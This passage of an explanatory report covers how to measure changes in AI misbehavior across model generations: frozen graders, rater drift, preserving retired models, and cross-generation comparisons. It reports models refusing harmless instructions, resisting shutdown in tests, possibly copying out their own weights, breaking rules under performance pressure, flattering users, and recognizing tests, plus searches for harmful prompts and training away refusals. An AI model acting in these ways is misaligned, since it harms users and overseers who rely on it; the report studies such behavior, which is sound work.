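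Hartmann and colleagues raise another risk that storing a grader doesn't prevent. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the models trained on what remained. If Perspective wrongly scored a text as harmless, the text could stay in the training data, the model could learn to write similar text, and Perspective could then score that as harmless too. A misbehavior test is therefore better with a grader that developers haven't used in training. This is hard to guarantee when the grader is a popular open-weight model, which is one reason to check its grades against human judgments.

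### When human graders become stricter

People also change how they grade. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a November preprint by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), measures this on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website write a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names.

Chen and colleagues took votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only those on pairs of unchanging models, meaning dated snapshots and open-weight models. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. Within pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18; the overall average was 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

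The pool of voters changed over those months, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, which could explain some of the increase. But returning voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

Harder prompts are another possible explanation. The data included only the prompts' length, language and labels for features such as difficulty, not their text. Accounting for these lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. An unmeasured change in the prompts could still account for part of the trend. The companies might also have changed how they served the models. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked had clearly stable answer lengths, but pairs of those models also showed an increase, of 1.16 points a month.

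In 2024, voters became more likely to reject both answers, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month. That share had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.

These voters were judging the quality of answers, and their standards rose as better models appeared. The study doesn't show people becoming more tolerant of misbehavior, which shifting baseline syndrome would predict if models behaved worse over time. Graders of misbehavior might become stricter or more lenient, and a study would need to measure this change directly.

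Chen and colleagues also tested a way to remove the drift. For each of 18 models with many votes, they used pairs that didn't include the model to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that from the votes on the model's own pairs. For example, if "both are bad" votes rose by 8 points for a model's pairs and by 7 points for pairs without it, 1 point would remain. The correction reduced the average trend for the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to 3.

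This correction removes whatever the pairs have in common, including any general increase in prompt difficulty. Chen and colleagues also suggest a stricter check that uses stored transcripts. If people grade the same answer to the same prompt in 2024 and 2026, any systematic difference in the grades must come from the people or their instructions.

### Grading old and new transcripts together

A tester can combine these precautions in a procedure to repeat with each new model:

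1. Choose an open-weight grader and store its weights, software, settings, instructions and cut-off score.
2. Build a reference set of a few hundred transcripts from several models, including borderline cases. Have several people label each one under written instructions, and keep their individual labels.
3. Mix the stored transcripts of the old models with those of the new one, remove names and dates, and grade them all in one batch.
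4. Grade the reference set in the same batch. If the grader's verdicts differ from last time by more than its usual variation between runs, find out what changed before comparing any models.
5. Ask people to label part of the reference set again without seeing the earlier labels, mixed with some new transcripts. This shows whether human standards have moved.

The third step matters most for the comparison. Suppose that graders in 2024 found misbehavior in 30% of an old model's transcripts, and graders in 2026 find it in 33% of a new model's. If the 2026 graders also find it in 36% of the old model's transcripts, the new model misbehaved less often by the same standard, although the original figures suggest that behavior became slightly worse. A report should give both figures for the old model so that readers can see how much the grading has changed.

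The human labels also allow a correction for the grader's mistakes. Let h be the share of real misbehavior that the grader catches, f the share of acceptable transcripts that it wrongly flags, and m the share of all transcripts that it flags. The estimated misbehavior rate is

r = (m − f) / (h − f)

If the grader catches 90% of the misbehavior in the reference set and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable transcripts, and it flags 14% of a new model's transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 10.6%. The correction is unreliable when misbehavior is rare, because a small error in the false-positive rate can be as large as the misbehavior rate itself. In that case it is better for people to read every transcript the grader flags, along with a random sample of the others.

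A frozen grader can also become less accurate without changing, because newer models may misbehave in subtler ways or write in a style it grades poorly. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of cases, and the grader raises no false alarms but catches 90% of the older model's misbehavior and only 70% of the newer one's. The measured rate would fall from 18% to 14% with no improvement in behavior. The tester has to add human-labelled transcripts from each new model to the reference set, and calculate the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately for each generation.

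## Preserving retired models so that they can be run again

A tester can store a test's prompts, harness and grader, but only the developer can store a closed model. To allow comparisons over time, the developer has to keep the weights, along with the software and settings that turned them into a working system, and let outsiders use that system. Public promises usually cover only the weights.

### What a working system needs besides weights

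Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count a model as open-weight only if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A retired closed model needs the same parts, along with whatever its developer built around them:

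- the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces. With a different tokenizer, the same numbers stand for different pieces of text, and the model receives nonsense.
- the inference software, which carries out the model's calculations and chooses each next piece of text. Providers often don't document how it makes that choice.
- the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Claude is one of the few closed chat products for which Michaelov and colleagues found any part of it published.
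- the filters that block or change requests and answers.
- the tools, such as web search or a calculator.
- suitable hardware, with enough memory and a type of chip that the old software supports.

Small technical differences can change a model's answers even when all these parts survive. One example is *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Michaelov and colleagues note that closed providers rarely disclose such details, so perhaps only the developer could restore the old conditions exactly.

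The system around a model can also make its published misbehavior rate ambiguous. In September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering their emotional or sensitive messages. The head of ChatGPT explained that this was a safety mechanism, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Running GPT-4o's weights alone would not reproduce how ChatGPT handled those conversations.

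An archive should let testers run a model both with and without its filters. Suppose an old product misbehaved in 4% of cases with its filter on and 15% with it off. A new model that misbehaves in 6% of cases without a filter is better than the old model without its filter, but worse than the old product with it. If the archive contains only the weights, a later tester can measure the 15% but not the 4%.

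The developer also has to decide which versions to keep. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognize prime numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and scores varied by as much as 60% between two versions of the same model. Studying that change would require both versions of each model. Versions that the public used for only a few days may be especially valuable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with plainly dangerous decisions, then withdrew it within days. Anyone studying flattery over time would want that version, but a policy of keeping only the final or most popular snapshot would lose it.

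### What developers have promised

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to preserve retired models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that see significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's stated reasons include the loss of research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, models' attempts to avoid shutdown in tests, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

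For each model it retires, Anthropic also writes a report that includes an interview with the model, and it keeps the interview transcripts. These records could interest historians, but they can't replace answers to a misbehavior test. The commitment doesn't mention the software, filters or system prompts that a faithful rerun would need. It also doesn't explain what would happen to the weights if the company failed or another company bought it.

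Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 after retiring it, which is an exception to the company's usual practice. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant requests for API access to the model liberally. The company does not commit to doing the same for other models.

Opus 3 is a useful but unusual baseline. Anthropic chose to keep it available partly because many users and researchers loved its character, and describes it as the company's most aligned model at the time of its release, meaning the one that best followed the values Anthropic intended. If companies keep only their best-behaved models available, later models will be compared with a high standard. A model from 2027 might misbehave more than Opus 3 and still misbehave less than most models from 2024. Researchers also need access to some of the badly behaved models, which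 are less likely to be kept for their popularity.

OpenAI has made no comparable public promise. It says its sales team may be able to offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown "in some cases", but that is a commercial arrangement. According to TIME's *When Your Favorite Chatbot Dies*, chief executive Sam Altman said in a 2025 livestream that the company might one day share a copy of GPT-4 as a "museum artifact". This suggests that OpenAI still had GPT-4 at the time, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to disclose whether it stores or deletes the weights of retired models, but didn't ask for access to them.

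Google's retirement pages don't mention old weights either. xAI has gone further and released the weights of some models. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition, lists Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. These releases show that a company can publish an older model's weights while still selling newer models. But they don't oblige xAI to release the weights of later models, and the company withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 while the TukaBench team was still testing them.

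### Who could run a retired model

In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) call on developers and policymakers to devise ways of retiring models that balance the developer's wish to restrict outdated models with the value of continued research on them. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on vale.rocks, describes several of their suggestions. Developers could run old models on request and charge users for the cost, or a public body or other third party could host models from many companies. Lawmakers could also ensure that developers face no penalties for keeping old models available.

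The table compares five arrangements. The ratings are judgments about how each would probably work.

| Arrangement | Cost | Security | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research access by application | Moderate; the developer runs servers when researchers need them | High; the weights stay with the developer | Low; the developer chooses the users |
| Periodic reruns by the developer | Low | Highest; outsiders receive only results | Lowest, unless outsiders supply the test and watch the run |
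| Deposit with a public institute | Moderate to high; a secure site and specialist staff | Depends on the institute, which becomes a second target for thieves | High |
| Delayed release of weights | Low for the developer; users pay for hardware | None after release | Complete |
| Reliance on existing open-weight models | Low for developers; users pay for hardware | No new risk | Complete, but these are different models |

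Research access to retired models is more useful than a fixed yearly test because it lets outsiders ask new questions, but someone else can end it. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that closed providers let users specify an exact version, keep earlier versions available for a reasonable period, and give trustworthy assurances that they do both. They know of no provider that does all this. Governments can also interrupt access. According to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 on national-security grounds and lifted the restriction within weeks. A research group that depended on a retired model could lose access in the same way.

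**Reruns by the developer** avoid giving outsiders the weights or even access to the model, but they leave the developer reporting on its own products. It would help if the developer published a hash of the weights when it releases a model. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file of any size, that changes if anyone alters the file. An outside auditor could calculate it again before each rerun. The auditor could also bring the test on the day, so that the developer can't tune the system to it. The hash of the weights wouldn't cover the system prompt and filters, so these would need their own hashes.

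**A public institute** could hold a copy of a retired model and decide who may use it. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, are partial precedents. According to Michaelov and colleagues, both give researchers free access to the internal workings of widely used open-weight models. A host for closed models would need much stronger security and an agreement with each developer. The agreement should cover the inference software as well as the weights, and provide for the developer's bankruptcy or sale. If the institute were in another country, export restrictions might also apply.

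Several groups have asked OpenAI for **delayed release**. On 7 October 2026, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish the weights of GPT-4o under a suitable license. The proposal excludes the training data, the training process and OpenAI's internal tools. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization had already asked for the March 2025 version under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. As a fallback, it asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model. 量子位 reported on 11 October that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign.

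Even if OpenAI agreed to release the weights, researchers would also need at least the tokenizer and a description of the architecture, which an earlier petition, *Save GPT-4o*, does request. Without OpenAI's filters and system prompts, they could measure the misbehavior of GPT-4o itself but not of ChatGPT as people used it. That would still be a large gain for many comparisons, because the weights could never change or disappear again.

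The developer's reluctance to release an old model is also understandable. As vale.rocks notes, the model may still contain techniques that help competitors, and the company gains little from releasing it. Waiting several years would reduce the risk of helping competitors, though nobody outside the company can judge how quickly its methods become obsolete.

**Existing open-weight models** need no new agreement, so they are the easiest choice for a study that starts today. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use them whenever possible. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) also recommend that psychologists prioritize open models and standardize how they report their methods. Open-weight models can still disappear from hosting sites, so a research group should keep its own copy and record where and when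 it downloaded the files.

Open-weight models don't suit every study, though. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are often the right choice for studying harm to users, because those are the systems people use. Campaigners plan to adapt open-weight models to imitate GPT-4o's style, but a model that sounds like GPT-4o may lie or refuse at quite different rates.

For misbehavior research, the best practical arrangement is probably for the developer to rerun its retired models every year with an outside auditor present, and for researchers with new questions to apply for access. Depositing a copy with a third party would protect against the developer failing or changing its mind. Releasing the weights would be better for independent research but is much harder to reverse.

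### What a yearly rerun would cost

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* questioned how far this applies to occasional use. The commenter expected most of the cost to come from answering millions of users, so running a model once a month would take very little computing. Difficult software setup could make it more expensive. The commenter also asked how OpenAI managed to offer about a hundred models.

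A rough calculation shows how much depends on the type of access. All the prices and speeds below are assumptions, not quotations from suppliers.

- The model has 500 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up one terabyte. The campaigners behind *Open Source GPT-4o* estimate GPT-4o's size at 200 to 500 billion, but OpenAI has not published it.
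- The model fits on one server with eight chips, which costs $3 per chip per hour, or $24 per hour in total.
- The test has 300 scenarios with ten runs each and 50,000 characters per run. At four characters per token, the unit of text a model processes, this is 37.5 million tokens.
- The server produces 1,000 tokens per second when it handles many runs at once. The test would then take about 10.4 hours. Allowing for loading, failed runs and the time an agent spends rereading earlier steps, the rerun takes 24 hours.
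- Staff time costs $100 per hour. A rerun takes 80 hours of work and continuous service takes 200 hours a year.
- Storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, and the developer keeps two copies.

| Yearly cost of one model | One rerun | Continuous service |
|---|---|---|
| Server time | $576 | $210,240 |
| Staff | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Storage | $480 | $480 |
| Total | about $9,100 | about $230,700 |

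Keeping a model in continuous service for a year costs about 25 times as much as rerunning it once. For twenty retired models, one rerun of each would cost about $181,000, and continuous service would cost about $4.6 million a year. Anthropic's claim that costs grow with the number of models can be true of both arrangements, but each additional model adds far more under continuous service.

The price of chips hardly affects this conclusion, because continuous service uses 365 times as much server time as a one-day rerun. The staff estimate matters more, as the commenter suspected. If restoring old software meant that a rerun took 800 hours of work, the rerun would cost about $81,000, still only about a third of the cost of continuous service. A real public service would probably need more than one server, because users expect quick answers at busy times, but a developer could save money by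 letting several rarely used models share a server.

As a compromise, the developer could load each retired model for two weeks a year and announce the dates in advance. Server time would cost about $8,100, and many research groups could run their own tests on the same setup during that period. Nobody would have to keep a server idle for the other fifty weeks.

Restoring a model on new hardware can change its behavior, so part of the rerun should repeat an old test. Suppose the model misbehaved in 30% of 300 independent cases before retirement and in 41% after restoration. The 11-point difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce. The tester should then look for a changed setting or filter before using the restored model as a baseline.

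### Theft, misuse and the small audience

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, agrees that losing old models harms comparative research, but argues that Anthropic should not have made its promise. He imagines a model that turns out, some time after release, to have extremely dangerous abilities in biological weapons, hacking or improving AI systems. If the developer keeps the weights, outsiders could steal them, or the model or a related AI could copy them out of the developer's systems. Haggstrom thinks the developer should be free to destroy the weights if the danger is severe enough.

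A reader replied to Haggstrom that the developer could move a dangerous model to a secure offline facility, where safety researchers could study it for a limited time before the developer permanently deleted it. Offline storage would make remote theft much harder but would not stop a dishonest employee from copying a disk. It also doesn't help if the danger is so great that no copy is acceptable. Haggstrom's argument is a good reason to add an exception to a preservation promise, and Anthropic's text has no such exception. It is a weaker reason to delete ordinary retired models that millions of people used without a disaster. If a developer has to delete a dangerous model, it could first record the model's answers to a wide range of test prompts, since later researchers will probably want to know how the model behaved.

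Misuse is a more common concern. Some older models lack safeguards that newer ones have and might provide, to use an example from vale.rocks, instructions for pipe bombs. Filters can reduce this risk for a hosted model, but a filter added later would also distort the measured misbehavior rate. It therefore makes sense to give only a small number of approved researchers access to the original configuration. According to vale.rocks, Johnson and Obradovich expected that charging for access would discourage people without a proper reason to use an old model. The essay objects that fees would also exclude people without money, and that a company could refuse a journalist investigating it. An independent committee with a small budget for fees would answer both objections.

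Once a developer releases weights, it can't keep them from anyone. The coalition that wants GPT-4o's weights points out that OpenAI rated the model's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action as low in August 2024. That supports releasing the weights, but a rating from before release may miss abilities that users discover later. Anyone with the weights can also train away a model's refusals, as Kowal and colleagues did with a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. A developer should therefore test a version without refusals before deciding whether to publish the weights. If that version adds little to what existing open-weight models can do, the case for withholding the weights is weaker.

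Companies also point to how few people use old models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* quotes the company's explanation that retiring models lets it concentrate on those most people use. In *Save GPT-4o*, campaigners dispute the figure, saying that ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 for months and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Both points could partly explain the low number, but neither shows how many people would have chosen GPT-4o freely.

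The petitions suggest that most supporters want to use the model, not study it. By 11 October 2026, 23,930 people had signed the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and 472 had signed the one for a research license. vale.rocks doubts that demand would support a separate organization to host old models, and these numbers somewhat support that doubt.

For comparisons over time, however, the number of users is a poor measure of a model's value. A single careful rerun costs about $9,100 and can inform everyone who reads the result, so it doesn't need thousands of customers to justify it. Low use is a strong argument against keeping a model in a consumer product, but it has little bearing on whether to keep a copy that researchers can start once a year.

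### What a law would have to require

A legal duty to keep records may leave a later researcher without a model to run. The difference depends on exactly what the developer has to keep:

| What the developer must keep | What a later researcher could do, if given access to it |
|---|---|
| Documents about the model and its tests | Learn what the developer tested and reported |
| Full test records, including prompts and answers | Grade the old answers again |
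| Weights and a working system | Ask the old model new questions |

According to the software blog tianpan.co's *The AI Feature Retirement Playbook* (2026), the EU AI Act requires companies to keep documentation for high-risk systems. If that is right, the duty belongs in the first row. It covers certain uses of AI, and a company could keep all the documents and still delete the weights. A blog is weak evidence for a point of law, so anyone relying on this duty should check the Act itself.

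The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 also need checking line by line for any duty to preserve models. A duty to publish a safety report or keep test results would not by itself require a developer to preserve the model. Even a duty to preserve the weights would not give outsiders access unless the text also provided for it. Anthropic presents its promise to preserve models as voluntary and cites no legal duty to do so.

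Australia's *Statement 40* requires government agencies retiring an AI system to make a decommissioning plan that identifies which components they will shut down, disable or reuse, and to manage the system's records properly. Developers could make a similar plan for each retired model. It should list the weights, tokenizer, inference software, system prompt and filters separately, and state who holds a copy of each and until when.

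Privacy law can conflict with keeping test records for a long time. According to tianpan.co, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, favors prompt deletion of personal data, while other rules call for long retention of records. Test records can contain personal data if testers use real conversations, so testers who want to keep their transcripts for ten years should write scenarios with invented people from the start.

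## Running one frozen test on several generations of models

Once testers have a frozen test and an older model that still runs, they can measure a change in misbehavior directly. They give every model the same prompts in the same harness within a few days, then have one grader score all the answers in a mixed batch.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Some prompts tempt nearly every model to misbehave and others tempt almost none. If two models answer the same prompts, testers can compare the results on each prompt, which removes much of this variation. Suppose each model answers each of n prompts once. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new model misbehaves, and c the number on which only the old one does. The change in the misbehavior rate, D, and its standard error, s, are

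D = (b − c) / n

s = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

For example, suppose an old model misbehaves on 90 of 300 prompts, a new one on 75, and both on 55. That leaves 35 prompts on which only the old model misbehaves (c) and 20 on which only the new one does (b). The rate falls by 5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is just enough to be statistically significant. A tester who treated the results as two separate samples would get a standard error of 3.6 points, and the same fall could easily be chance.

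McNemar's test is a standard significance test based on b and c. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) used it to compare six models on the same 600 prompts, with a correction for making many comparisons. Grok-4 gave harmful responses more often than each of the other five. The models ran without system prompts or content filters, so the result applies to the models and not to the products built around them.

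The formula for s doesn't work when a test has several versions of each scenario, because their results aren't independent. Testers can use a *paired bootstrap* instead. A program draws scenarios at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of a scenario together. It calculates both models' rates on that draw, subtracts one from the other, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval.

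### Rises and falls between generations

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* applies this method to nine product families. Its test, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios with two variants each, so each model gets up to 80 runs. The team ran models from 2025 and their successors on the same scenarios.

| Family | Models compared | Older | Newer | Change in points (95% interval) |
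|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
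| MiniMax M | 2 and 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

The misbehavior rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance. The intervals for the other seven families include zero. The graders scored severity from 0 to 5 and counted 3 or more as misbehavior. Average severity fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

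The Grok and GPT rises are probably somewhat overstated, because old and new models were not graded in quite the same way. The graders were GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team took the median of their scores but excluded each grader's scores for its own runs, so GPT-5.5 was scored by three graders and GPT-5.1 apparently by all four. Including the excluded scores would lower GPT-5.5's rate from 21.2% to 17.5% and Grok 4.20's from 62.8% to 59.0%. The rises would then shrink to about 11 points for GPT and 19 for Grok.

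Temperature may be another small inconsistency in the settings. The team reports a temperature of 0 for every model, but Anthropic's own service rejects that setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Software between the harness and the model may have dropped it.

The team also did not test GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so the rise between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 could have come with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Testing the two missing models would help show which. The full exercise covered 21 models and cost roughly $1,500 to $2,500 in fees, so rechecking one family should be cheap if it is done while GPT-5.1 is still available.

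### Counting harm and counting non-refusals

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight model family. He gave each model the same 400 harmful requests once. He also ran an automated search three times per model for prompts that would get harmful answers. The search procedure was the same for every model, but the prompts it found differed. The table gives the average of the three searches.

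| Model | Fixed requests: harmful answers | Search: harmful answers | Search: answers that weren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

All three measures are highest for Gemma 3 and lowest for Gemma 4. Comparing only the first and last models would show an improvement and miss the deterioration in between.

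The last two columns differ because a model can answer a harmful request without giving harmful help, for example by replying with general remarks or misunderstanding the question. In the first version of his paper, Mitra counted every non-refusal as a success for the attacker, which gave rates two to three times as high as when he also required the answer to be harmful. On copyright, the added requirement lowered the rate from 100% for every generation to between 16% and 34%. The overall order of the four models stayed the same, but a reader who compared a non-refusal rate from one paper with a harm rate from another could mistake the difference in method for a large improvement in the models.

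With only three searches per model, Mitra does not claim statistical significance. All three searches on Gemma 3 gave higher harm rates than any on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but a separation that complete between two models would happen by chance one time in ten. The fixed requests give stronger evidence. If they count as 400 independent cases, the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is about three times its standard error, even without pairing the two models' answers to each request. The grader, a small language model, is the weak point. A larger model checked 46 answers that the grader had labeled harmful and agreed on 34.

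The overall rates also hide large changes within topics. In the searches, Gemma 4's rate on cybercrime was 2%, down from 83% for Gemma 3, but its rate on misinformation was 53%, compared with 17% for Gemma 2. Prompts found against one generation produced harm in other generations only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A test built from one generation's failures already favors its successors, and with so few prompts carrying over, it could make them look far safer than a new search would.

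### Grading old and new answers at different times

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used human graders. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts asking for illegal, unethical or false material. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. Four models answered the prompts in the first phase, and four successors answered them in the second. The table gives the share of attempts that produced harmful content.

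| Models compared | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |

The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 comes entirely from prompts with images. GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text-only prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial help where earlier models refused, and graders may have rated some of that help as mildly harmful.

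The first-phase figures are uncertain because the paper's text and table differ. In the text, GPT-4o's harm rates are 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, which would make the rise to GPT-5 much larger. Qwen VL Plus's rates are 36% and 32%, and their average of 34% equals Qwen Omni's rate, so Qwen's improvement would disappear. Harm rates rise for GPT and Claude and fall for Pixtral under either set of figures.

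The prompts stayed the same, but the answers from each phase were graded separately. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve rated the second. Ford and colleagues allowed for differences between individual raters in one of their analyses, but they couldn't measure whether the raters' standards had changed, because the second group rated no old answers. They could still measure this by having one group rate a sample of answers from both phases.

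### A trend across 72 models

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested many more models but did not compare each one with its predecessor. They put 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each the same 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 graded whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

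Later models generally had lower violation rates. The *rank correlation* between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every later model had a lower rate than every earlier one, and 0 would mean there was no tendency either way.

The mix of models probably accounts for part of that figure. Closed models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open-weight models. Within the two groups, the correlations with release date were weaker, at −0.403 and −0.463. A sample with more closed models among the later releases would show a stronger overall trend than either group does. Larger open-weight models also had fewer violations than smaller ones, but later release still predicted fewer violations after Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size.

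Models could have become safer just by refusing more instructions of every kind, so the test also included a harmless instruction with similar wording for each harmful one. Across all 72 models, the rate of refusing harmless instructions had almost no correlation with the violation rate. Among Claude models, however, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. Some of the safety gain within that family may therefore come from general caution.

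### Why the directions differ

The results differ partly because the tests measure different behavior. The robot study uses openly harmful orders, which developers have for years trained models to refuse. In ODCV-Bench, nobody asks the agent to do harm. It has to notice that a shortcut to its target breaks a rule, and not take it. A model can get better at refusing harmful orders while getting worse at resisting the pressure to take such shortcuts.

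The studies also cover different periods. The robot study goes back to a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which violated the principles in 93.3% of cases. Misbehavior could have fallen sharply between 2024 and 2025 and then risen between 2025 and 2026. In the robot study, Claude and GPT models improved steadily with release date, while the trend for Gemini and Qwen models was weaker or changed direction.

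| Study | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | Two families got worse under performance pressure | A trend for all models, or a rate in real use |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 was probably worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 | A claim about other families |
| Two-phase study | GPT and Claude probably got worse on prompts with images | An exact amount, because the graders changed |
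| Robot study | Later models broke fewer rules when given harmful orders | A claim that each new model is safer than the last |

Some fixed tests show little change. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on four existing safety tests and found that each model family behaved much the same across generations. On one test of hateful content, three generations of small Llama models complied harmfully with less than 0.12% of the toxic prompts. Rates that low can barely fall further, so the test may be saturated for this family. The study's two grading models also differed a lot in their judgments of harmful compliance.

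An unchanged test can also mislead because the models taking it have changed. Newer models may have trained on the prompts or may recognize the test, and either can make them look better behaved than they are. Older models may have been too weak to misbehave, which makes them look better behaved too. These errors can cancel out when the generations are compared, so similar scores don't prove that behavior stayed the same.

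### Prompts that a model has trained on

*Contamination*, the leak of test prompts into training data, can happen by accident, when a developer collects text from the web, or deliberately, when a developer uses known failures to train the next model. A model trained before the prompts were published can't have learned from the published copy, so contamination mostly affects the newer models in a comparison.

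Contamination can't easily explain a rise in misbehavior. The requests that Mitra used come from a collection that has been public since 2024, and Gemma 3 still did worse on them than Gemma 2. Contamination could more easily explain the later fall in misbehavior from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Later reruns of ODCV-Bench will have the same problem, because its team has published the scenarios, transcripts and graders' verdicts.

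Filters that screen prompts can have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter with the highest accuracy on public prompts (91.0%) scored only 33.8% on newly written ones, though the new prompts were also subtler.

The remedy is to write parallel prompts and keep some unpublished. A team could write 600 scenarios, assign them at random to two sets of 300, and publish only one set. Suppose the two models then have these misbehavior rates:

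| | Published set | Unpublished set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 31% |
| New model | 12% | 24% |

The new model improves by 18 points on the published set and by 7 on the unpublished set. The 11-point difference estimates how much the new model gained from having seen the published prompts. Its standard error is almost 5 points if the team ignores the pairing, so detecting smaller effects would require more scenarios. Random assignment matters because an unpublished set written later, by other people, might be harder.

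Testing a closed model can expose unpublished prompts, because the team has to send them to the developer's service, where the developer may be able to store them. A team could divide its reserve into several parts, use a new part every year or two, and keep the older parts for comparison. The method also can't detect training on prompts that resemble the test. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar scenarios, the model's misbehavior rate will fall on both the published and reserve prompts, whether or not it behaves better in unfamiliar situations.

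### Tests that a model recognizes

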